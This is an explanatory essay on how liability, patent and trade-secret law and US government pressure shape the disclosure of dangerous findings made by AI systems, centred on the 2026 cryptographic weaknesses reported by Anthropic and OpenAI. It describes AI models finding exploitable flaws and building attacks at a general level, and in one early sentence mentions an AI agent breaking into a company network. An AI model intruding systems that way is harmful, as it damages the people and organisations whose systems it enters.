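# How liability and intellectual property rules shape the disclosure of dangerous discoveries made by AI

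## Hazardous discoveries by AI and the choices open to the developer

AI systems now do a good deal of research that people used to do, such as looking for flaws in software, proving theorems, designing molecules and planning experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "AI Scientist" only for a system that runs the whole cycle of forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it in light of the result. Some of what AI systems find is dangerous. A flaw in a common program is useful both to people who defend computers and to people who attack them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of gene therapy, where the underlying knowledge could also help someone engineer a pathogen. Such knowledge is called dual-use because it can serve protective or ordinary purposes as well as harmful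 ones.

A hazardous discovery is a finding, made wholly or largely by an AI system, that would help someone cause serious harm if it became known. The developer is the company that runs the system and first holds the discovery. The developer must decide who else learns of the discovery, and patents, trade secrets, liability, state secrecy powers and reporting duties all affect that decision.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as any risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A hazardous discovery is narrower, because an AI system must have found the information and the harm must come through somebody's use of it. A chatbot that repeats a recipe from an old textbook has not made a discovery. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network has caused an incident rather than made a hazardous discovery,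 although the flaw it used to get in may well be one.

### The finding, the method and the capability

After a discovery, the developer has three kinds of information that are easy to confuse: the finding itself, such as the location of a flaw and what an attacker could do with it; the method, which for an AI system means the prompts, tools and computing effort that led to the finding; and the knowledge that its model can produce such findings. A leaked method may expose similar weaknesses as well as the one described in the finding. When Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they restricted access to the findings, kept the methods unpublished and tightened security around the models.

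Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, where the danger lies in specific details, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. Sometimes such a reader needs only a demonstration that the thing is possible. Clumsy concealment can increase the danger, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having.

Google has already had to decide how to disclose a dangerous discovery, though people made it, not an AI system. Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, found a way to cut by about a factor of ten the resources a future quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he had published similar improvements before but met pushback this time. So in March 2026 Google published an estimate of the resources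 the attack would need and withheld the design. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that the team backed its claim with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that let outsiders check the claim without seeing the design.

The secret lasted 63 days, until André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits needing similar resources to Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe an open contest in which more than a hundred people working with AI agents had brought the resource score below half of Google's by late July. They offer the comparison only as context, since the two efforts count resources differently.

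Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, relays Gidney's own explanation that the announcement drew attention to the problem and that knowing a solution exists makes it much easier to find. Gidney also points out that an earlier paper from the same team contained the key technique. This weakens the case as evidence about announcements, because the technique was already in print and Schrottenloher might have found the solution anyway.

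Announcing a discovery made by AI can be enough to let others repeat it. If the method is little more than asking a strong model the right question, the announcement tells anyone with an equally strong model what to ask. Releasing a fix can also expose the flaw it repairs. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model could turn flaws that were public but not yet widely patched into working attacks, so the release of a patch starts a race between attackers and everyone who has yet to install it.

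### The options, from closed to open

The developer has six options. They do not exclude one another, and a single finding often passes through several.

1. Silence. The developer tells nobody outside the company. This need not be a strategy. On the dashboard where Anthropic tracks the software flaws its models find, the company acknowledges holding confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.
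2. Private notice to government. Officials can organise a defence without alerting attackers, though a state's intelligence services may also have a use for the finding.
3. Private notice to those who can fix the problem. For software this means the vendor or the volunteers who maintain the code. Coordinated disclosure is the version in which publication follows after an agreed delay. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in other people's software, including those that AI agents find.
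4. Managed access. The developer gives sensitive details only to vetted people under conditions. Project Glasswing, a partner programme built around Anthropic's Mythos model, began this way and later let its members pass findings on to outsiders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. A developer can ration a capability in the same manner. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.
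5. Announcement without the method. The public learns that the finding exists and perhaps what it affects. Google did this with its quantum circuits. Anthropic did something close to it with Mythos Preview, describing the model's skill while withholding details of the more than 99% of flaws that still had no patch.
6. Full publication. Anyone can read the finding, check it and use it.

Proposals often combine public and private disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a short public report on models that a company uses only in-house, and fuller private reports to regulators or outside evaluators.

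When a developer chooses one of the closed options, outsiders cannot tell whether it is being prudent or doing what is convenient. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective opacity. It proposes that a committee, with its members named, record who might misuse the material, how likely and how large the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would suffice, what level of disclosure it chose, and when it will review the decision.

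The developer's choices depend largely on whether anyone can fix the hazard. A hazard is fixable if a patch, replacement or screening rule can remove it once the right people know about it. In two fictional examples, Find A is a flaw in a widely used software library that the maintainers can patch in 90 days, and Find B is a biological technique with no ready fix.

Ninety days is a realistic deadline but an optimistic estimate of how long a patch will take, so Find A is a favourable case. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day limit for reports made before January 2027, after which the default falls to 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest. But of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 2 November 2026, it knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Some of those reports were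 only days old, so the share will rise. Still, the figures give some support to the argument in *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) that finding flaws now takes few resources and the bottleneck is what happens after somebody records them.

### The developer's sum

Suppose the developer scores each option and picks the one with the highest total:

U = R + S − L − G

R is the gain from publicity, in customers, investors, recruits and scientific credit. It matters a lot to companies about to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were in September 2026. R can also be negative. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets.

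S is the value of what the developer keeps secret. It may include the value of the finding, if the developer can use or sell it, but more of S often comes from the method and the lead it gives over rivals. A developer that announces the finding without the method keeps much of S, at least until someone else catches up.

L is expected damages, roughly the chance that a court holds the developer liable multiplied by what the developer would then have to pay. Publishing a discovery can raise L because someone hurt by its misuse may sue the developer. Staying silent can also raise L if someone hurt by an unrepaired flaw argues that the developer should have warned of it.

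G is the cost of state sanctions or restrictions, such as a fine for a missed report, an order not to publish, or limits on selling the model. Telling officials about a capability can raise G, because the government may then restrict it.

The formula leaves out conscience. Managers and staff may care a great deal about who gets hurt, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. So U describes the pressure on a developer better than it predicts what a particular developer will do.

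Patent and trade secret law affect what a developer gains or loses by publishing a discovery. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention for a limited time in return for a public description of it, so the holder can publish and still profit. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publishing the information ends its trade secret protection. Tomašev and colleagues expect that well-funded companies may turn from patents to trade secrets if patent offices refuse to protect inventions made by AI alone.

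Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took reasonable care; US courts impose it mainly for defective products and abnormally dangerous activities. L can include either kind of liability. A safe harbour shields a party from specified legal consequences if it meets stated conditions, such as giving prompt private notice. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that safe harbours could encourage developers to report risks early enough for someone to act.

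### Why the developer's sum differs from society's

The value of disclosure to society is its defensive benefit minus the harm from misuse. Neither R nor S counts directly, because a company gains a lead or headlines mostly at its rivals' expense. S does matter indirectly, because the prospect of profit leads companies to fund research, including research that finds hazards before attackers do.

People outside the company bear most of the harm from a hazardous discovery and receive most of the benefit of disclosing it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, starts from the observation that the people subject to AI systems bear the harm, while the companies behind the systems are the ones able to prevent it. The users protected by a patch, meanwhile, pay the developer nothing for finding the flaw. Damages shift part of the cost of the harm to the developer, but only if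 a victim can trace the injury to the developer and win in court, and never beyond what the company can pay.

Silence also benefits the developer because hardly anyone can detect it. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that the public record of AI misbehavior consists of what developers chose to publish, so it is bound to undercount. The same must be true of discoveries. Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that commit the company to a finding without revealing it. Outsiders can later check the published details against the fingerprint. But the ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it cannot expose a discovery that the company means to keep secret.

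The net effect of disclosure on society is hard to estimate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's earlier argument that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the field. It adds that no public benchmark yet measures this balance for agents that do research on their own. Gidney's case for publishing is that people cannot plan a defence sensibly without knowing what resources an attack requires.

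Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how the developer's choice can go wrong in both directions.

| Discovery and option | R | S | L | G | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find A, silence | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Find A, private notice to maintainers | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Find B, silence | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Find B, announcement without the method | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

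The developer stays silent about Find A because silence leaves it half a million dollars better off, even if a patch would save the library's users hundreds of millions. It announces Find B for the publicity, although defenders have no fix to apply and everyone else learns that the technique is possible. An expected fine of one million dollars for silence would lead the developer to disclose Find A. The same fine would increase the advantage of announcing Find B from two million dollars to three million, unless the developer could avoid the fine by privately notifying the government.

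## The cryptographic weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Between July and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced this choice over a series of discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and lets computers check who they are dealing with. Anthropic published some of its results in full. Other findings went privately to the US government, and in early December the public still did not know which algorithms they affected.

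### July: two attacks published in full

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's Mythos Preview model found mostly on its own. Anthropic made them public on 28 July.

One attack is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a contest that NIST, the US standards agency, runs to find signatures that would withstand quantum computers. Mathematicians had already proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's structure would make an attack possible. Mythos found one after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need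 keys twice as long to regain the security its designers had promised, which removes much of its appeal.

The other attack concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. The version in question repeats a scrambling step ten times, but cryptographers often study weakened versions with fewer steps. Mythos sped up the best known attack on a seven-step version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10^31 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice, and the full ten-step version remains unbroken.

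Anthropic notified HAWK's designers in June and sent advance copies of the research to the US government and other companies. It alerted NIST's public mailing list about HAWK on the day it released the results. It then published nearly everything about the findings and how they were made: both papers, working code for the HAWK attack, its researcher's prompts, and a record of the model's reasoning when it came up with the main idea for AES.

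Anthropic withheld the details of some lesser results, including an attack on a weakened form of LEA, a cipher in an international standard, because it said it did not yet fully understand those results. Mythos had taken a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it worked.

The post ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate consequences for systems in use, and Anthropic proposed that universities, governments and companies work out the answer together. Anthropic also called the two published attacks the strongest it had found so far. If that was true, it probably found the weaknesses it has kept secret after late July, though it has never said when.

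### The private reports and the request to pause

The developers had begun talking to the government by the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation of much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center is a government office that works with AI developers. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work.

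The news reports agree that there was a request but differ on who complied and when. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that all three companies paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did.

- Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of Reuters' two sources.
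- Google brought its cryptography research more or less to a standstill in November, according to both.
- OpenAI has no firm start date. Reuters cites a report of 30 November in The Information that OpenAI had recently paused. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, puts the OpenAI pause in November too, but mostly retells the Reuters story.

The date of the request is also unclear. Wheatley places the order to halt in the week of the official warnings, which would be after the pauses it supposedly caused. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account in which the NSA made the request some weeks before, asking both companies to stop and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. If this second-hand summary is right, some work could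 have continued during a "pause", which may be why reporters heard different things.

A pause since October is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's publication of new cryptographic research at the end of November. Anthropic may have finished that research earlier, or the request may not have covered it. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has explained the discrepancy, and nobody has confirmed the pause on the record. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to a joint statement with Anthropic that does not mention a pause.

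### 30 November to 5 December

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions. Cryptographers have based most of the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, on certain lattice problems because they are so hard to solve. One paper described a new quantum attack on some lattices with extra structure, and the other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

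According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic showed the results beforehand to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The company said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". In its initial assessment, the panel agreed that the attack does not break the US standards, but it expected the attack to improve.

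Two days later, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA disclosed in a joint statement that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA issued its own text urging operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agencies did not identify the companies or the algorithms in either text.

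Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, immediately endorsed the call. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) quotes the academic cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were among the companies the government had meant. Each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months" and had promptly told the US government. Both had since consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also announced that they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, a move they had previously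 expected to take several years. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent.

The announcement was cautious and withheld the method, but it still contained information that could help a rival find the weaknesses. A rival could learn from it that they lie in the underlying mathematics, where a search for programming errors would miss them, that they affect older algorithms rather than the post-quantum standards, and that AI models can find them. Google's announcement about quantum circuits carried the same kind of risk, except that Google had named its target.

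### Confusion and falling prices

Because the lattice papers and the official warnings came out so close together, many people thought they concerned the same findings. Matishak and Martin wrote on 2 December that it was not clear whether the agencies had Anthropic's lattice research in mind. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's only statement, on 3 December, expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after a review of the research "Anthropic reported". That apparently meant the lattice papers, and NIST did not address the secret finds, so its statement did not clear up the confusion. The two companies explained the distinction only on 5 December, and ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) then reported it to a wider public.

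Officials would not name an algorithm, so experts guessed, and Soghoian collected several of their guesses. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that his firm had received a briefing and that people should assume trouble for both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which together secure most web traffic. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that someone may have found an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve "was broken". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the advisories.

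Valsorda's inference is reasonable but uncertain. Matishak and Martin note that the flagged algorithms are not approved for US national security systems. This gives the NSA an ordinary reason to want them removed from those systems.

Some of the disagreement was about what "broken" means. Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken as soon as an attack beats the security its designers promised, even if the attack would take too long to carry out. Larger versions of HAWK are broken in that sense. So Schneier's source could be right, and so could the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

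Cryptocurrency holders suffered losses as Bitcoin fell by more than 20% and Ethereum by 15%, according to Wheatley, who blames a disclosure on Friday 4 December. Reuters links Bitcoin's fall to the warnings of Wednesday 2 December. Rumours that Anthropic had broken RSA were also circulating that week, and no one has separated their effect from that of the official announcements.

Soghoian's larger worry is that organisations will panic and replace their encryption in a hurry, which costs more than a planned change and may disable important systems. However, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, both sped up their own moves to new encryption after the warnings. Defenders could act on a disclosure with almost no specifics because the advice was the same whichever old algorithm was at fault.

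### Why some results stayed secret

Three features of the finds go some way to explain how the companies treated them.

| Result | Practical effect on systems in use | Replacement | Signs that others could find it | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK attack | None; nobody had deployed HAWK | Other signature schemes | Earlier work had pointed to the symmetry | Designers and government first, then full publication |
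| Attack on weakened AES | None; the full cipher stands | Not needed | A long line of similar attacks | Advance copies, then full publication |
| Lattice attack | None today; it needs a quantum computer and does not break the standards | Lattices are themselves the replacement for older cryptography | No public evidence | Government and outside panel first, then full publication |
| Weaknesses announced in December | Some, though officials see no immediate threat | Post-quantum standards, after a slow migration | Two companies separately found weaknesses | Government first, then announcement without the method |

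The pattern of disclosure best matches whether a result affected systems in use. Of the results in the table, Anthropic published the three that could not hurt anyone now, and the two companies withheld the details of the one group that might. Anthropic also held back the LEA attack, which is harmless today, but said it did so because its analysis was unfinished. The availability of a replacement matches the pattern less well. Lattice cryptography already protects much traffic and has fewer ready substitutes than the older algorithms, yet Anthropic published its attack on it. Four cases are too few to show which factor mattered more, and the government was much more closely involved in the last of them.

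The December weaknesses are fixable in that replacements exist, but putting them in place will take much longer than a 90-day patch. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order requires US agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for signatures, and everything else by 2035. The NSA warns that some devices have cryptography built into the hardware, which may be impossible to update. It also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New encryption cannot protect what they have already copied. Publishing an attack could expose that data, but if nothing had been disclosed, adversaries would have been able to collect more of it.

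How long the secret can last depends on the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else independently finds the same thing. If that rate is r, the chance that a secret survives for n years is (1 − r)^n. Suppose r is 50%, which is an invented figure. The secret would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting until mid-2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their own encryption, but only a 6% chance of lasting until the end of 2030. At that rate, secrecy would provide some valuable months, but far less time than the whole migration needs.

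The real rate of rediscovery is unknown, but there are reasons to think it high. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates describe models in general, and a Chinese developer would also have to apply its model to the right problem. Anthropic and OpenAI stressed that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They offered this as a reason to migrate quickly and to keep doing research, but it is also a reason not to rely on secrecy for long.

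The companies have said they test for such weaknesses because they want to know what a model can do before they release it, and because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They have not explained each decision to withhold information. "Close consultation" with the government could mean that officials asked the companies to withhold the names of the algorithms, that the companies proposed it, or that everyone agreed from the start. The public record does not show which of these happened, or whether either company would have published more without government involvement.

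It also does not show what part commercial interest played. ABC News dates Anthropic's stock market debut to 19 November, eleven days before the lattice papers. News that a company's models worry the NSA may impress investors, but it may also lead to restrictions that frighten them. Nobody has produced evidence that either prospect affected the timing.

The NSA's motives are even harder to read, because the agency benefits from secure encryption at home and weak encryption abroad. Soghoian told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". He also asks whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses before the companies reported them, which only people with access to classified material can answer. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. This is weak evidence that the NSA didn't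 already know, since an ally may not know everything the NSA knows.

### Whether the law required or forbade any of this

No public account identifies a law that required or forbade any of the companies' decisions. Anthropic followed the custom of its field when it warned HAWK's designers in July, and NIST runs its contest so that outsiders will attack the candidates. Anthropic also chose to show the lattice results before publication to an outside review panel, which gave advice but had no power to stop publication.

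The private reports to the government seem to have been voluntary too. In August the NSA took a key role in a new federal programme for testing AI models, which *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as voluntary. It is not public whether the companies reported the weaknesses through that programme. The June executive order imposes duties on agencies that must replace their encryption, but it contains no known instruction for a developer that discovers a flaw.

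The news reports describe the pause as a response to a request, though Wheatley also calls it an order, and Soghoian writes that the NSA imposed it. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, but he does not name the legal power behind it. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to agree to a pause that no statute requires. This makes G large in the developer's calculation, even without a formal penalty.

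The December silence is the step most likely to have some legal force. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, but the penalty he mentions is that anyone who talks may lose access to further information. That sounds more like a confidentiality agreement or an informal understanding than a threat of prosecution. In principle, the government could also have issued a secrecy order, which bars disclosure of an invention described in a patent application, but nobody has reported a patent application for the attack.

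The NSA has reportedly drafted rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

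## Patents on discoveries made by AI

Patents are the only kind of intellectual property that rewards owners for telling the public how something works. This suits ordinary inventions such as new drugs, but the developer of an AI system that makes a hazardous discovery often cannot get a patent, and when it can, the patent may reward the wrong disclosures.

### How the patent bargain works

A patent application contains a description of the invention and a set of claims, which are numbered sentences defining what others may not do without permission. The description must be clear enough for someone skilled in the field to follow, as Stanford Law School's *Patent Law's Disclosure Standards and AI* explains. The patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing, whether or not it has decided to grant a patent. An examiner checks that the invention is new, useful, not obvious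 and of a kind the law protects. If the office grants the patent, the owner can sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without permission. The patent expires 20 years after the filing date, and anyone may then use the invention.

An applicant can keep an application secret by withdrawing it in time to stop publication, and one who files only in the United States can ask the patent office not to publish unless it grants the patent. Filing therefore gives a developer a priority date and up to 18 months to decide whether to disclose the discovery, although the US government can impose a secrecy order during that time.

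Patent rules also affect when a developer discloses a discovery. US law lets inventors publish first and file within a year. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before filing normally loses the right to a patent. A developer that wants European protection therefore has a reason to delay any public warning until it has filed, though a confidential warning to the people who can fix the problem does not affect its right to a patent.

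A patent application must reveal the finding but usually not the method that led to it. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) notes that drug patents need not explain how the compound was found, and that even companies devoted to AI drug discovery usually leave this out. This suits a developer whose lead over rivals lies in its models and prompts, since it can patent the finding and keep the method as a trade secret. But if the finding itself is dangerous, the patent office will publish the information a careful developer would withhold.

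### The need for a human inventor

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought patents on a beverage container and a flashing light, and named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, ruled that only a human being can be an inventor. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) explains that the court relied on the wording of the statute, which calls an inventor an "individual", requires an oath, and uses the pronouns "himself" and "herself" but never "itself". In 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

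Singh, Sareen and Joshi, in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, find that the US, the EU and India all require a human inventor, and King finds the same requirement in the UK. South Africa did grant a patent naming the AI system DABUS as inventor, but *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that the country's patent office does not examine applications.

*Thaler* left open what happens when a person makes an invention with the help of AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) answered in November 2025 with its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and bases inventorship on whether a human conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite idea of the complete invention in the inventor's mind. The inventor needs "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem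 at hand", and a general goal or research plan is not enough.

The guidance may make discoveries from autonomous research harder to patent than the 2024 guidance it replaced, although it looks favorable to companies that use AI. Under the 2024 guidance, the human had to have made a significant contribution, a test taken from the rules for joint inventors. The new guidance requires the human to have known every element of the claimed invention, clearly enough that making it work would take only ordinary skill. Someone who tells an AI system to look for an attack on a cipher, and reads the answer 60 hours later, has contributed only a goal and may not meet that test.

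*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) gives a harmless example of the same difficulty. An AI system generated nearly thirty million candidate antibiotics and filtered them against criteria set by researchers, who then made and tested 22. One, DN1, worked well against a common bacterium. The researchers had defined the problem and the criteria, but they did not know DN1's structure until the system produced it. Goldstein and Holman, who are patent lawyers, do not say who the legal inventor was, because they do not have all the facts.

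A person's work after the AI has produced an answer may count toward a patent. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that an engineer who can explain why one machine-made candidate works and the others do not has, in substance, met the legal requirement to describe the invention, while merely picking a candidate is not enough. The two Anthropic researchers who spent nearly a month checking the AES attack came to understand it, but it is doubtful that understanding a finished answer amounts to conceiving it.

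The US patent office's guidance on AI and inventorship does not bind courts, and no judge had ruled on it by mid-November 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert by the law firm Nixon Peabody. The firm's lawyers expect a human to have a stronger claim to be the inventor if they gave the system detailed instructions, such as to search particular patients' genetic data for genes that meet stated conditions. If the human only asked it to find any possible therapy in cancer data, the lawyers expect the claim would also need creative selection or testing by a human afterwards.

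A 2026 ruling has made it riskier to list the wrong inventors on a patent. Fortress Iron had left two co-inventors off its patents on garden railings and could later find only one of them. A court can correct the list of inventors only after giving notice to everyone concerned, and nobody could notify the missing man. Judge Lourie (2026), in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, held for the Federal Circuit that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner cannot correct the list. Fortress Iron (2026) filed a petition in May, but IPWatchdog still treated the ruling as good law in September.

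The case did not involve AI, but lawyers quickly saw its relevance to AI inventions. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) discusses what happens if a lawsuit reveals that AI alone conceived an invention credited to a human. There would be no lawful inventor to name instead, so the patent apparently could not be saved. Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including claims that humans did conceive.

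In practice many such patents may survive, because the challenger has to prove the mistake by clear and convincing evidence. IPWatchdog observes that if the record is too thin to show who conceived an invention, it is also too thin to prove that the named inventor did not. This gives a developer a reason to say little about what its AI system did. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) notes that most countries do not require applicants to explain how they arrived at an invention. If Anthropic had sought a patent on its AES attack, the prompts and record of the model's reasoning that it published would have helped anyone trying to overturn the patent.

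### Discoveries that patent law excludes

Even a discovery with an undisputed human inventor may not be patentable. A mathematical result is not patentable as such in the United States or Europe, although a practical application of one may be. The inventors of the RSA encryption system, for example, obtained a US patent that lasted until 2000. A developer could try to claim an attack on encryption as a computer process for recovering keys, but a US court might well treat that as an abstract idea implemented on a computer. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the way the Federal Circuit applies such exclusions to computer-related inventions, which leaves the Federal Circuit's approach in place.

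US law specifically excludes only one kind of weapon from patenting. The Atomic Energy Act bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, so a technique that is also useful in a power station is not barred. There is no similar exclusion for biological methods or software. American judges once had a broader rule. In 1817 Justice Joseph Story gave an invention for poisoning people as an example of something too harmful to patent. But in 1999 the Federal Circuit observed that courts had not applied that principle broadly in recent years, and it has little force today.

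The European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would offend public order or morality, but the European Patent Office interprets this exclusion narrowly. Its guidelines for examiners give anti-personnel mines as an obvious case for refusal. Under the same guidelines, the exclusion does not apply to a process for breaking open locked safes, because a locksmith could use it in an emergency even though a burglar could use it too. Most dual-use discoveries are closer to the second example, so the exclusion probably would not cover them.

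These exclusions weakly discourage disclosure by removing a reward for publishing, but they don't forbid anyone to publish. The European Patent Office can also omit offensive material from the applications it publishes, which at least keeps the patent system from spreading the worst of that material.

### Find A and Find B

The two fictional discoveries, a flaw in a software library and a biological technique with no ready fix, do very differently under these rules.

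| Test | Find A, the software flaw | Find B, the biological technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human conception | Unlikely for the flaw if an AI agent found it; possible for a repair that a person designed | Depends on whether a scientist had the specific technique in mind |
| Kind of discovery | The flaw is a fact about existing code; a new repair or scanning tool might qualify | A laboratory process can qualify if it does more than state a natural law |
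| Exclusion for danger | None likely | None in the US; in Europe, only if it has no respectable use |
| Publication after 18 months | More than a year after the patch | Before defenders have a fix |
| Likely buyers of a licence | Almost none | Drug companies and laboratories |

For Find A, a patent is nearly useless. The maintainers need to know about the flaw within days, and they will not pay for permission to repair their own code. Patenting the repair could even do harm, because volunteers might hesitate to install it. A patent would also do little to stop criminals, who are the people most eager to use the flaw. The owner would have to identify them, sue and collect damages, and the threat of damages won't deter someone already willing to break into a hospital's computers.

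Find B has legitimate users who would obey a court and could afford a licence. The patent could be valuable if the technique also helps to make medicines, but its description would have to teach a skilled reader how to carry the technique out. For a dangerous technique, a description that meets this disclosure standard is therefore worse than one that fails it. *Patenting AI Discoveries in Life Sciences* (2026) treats the standard as one of three obstacles for applicants, along with inventorship and eligibility.

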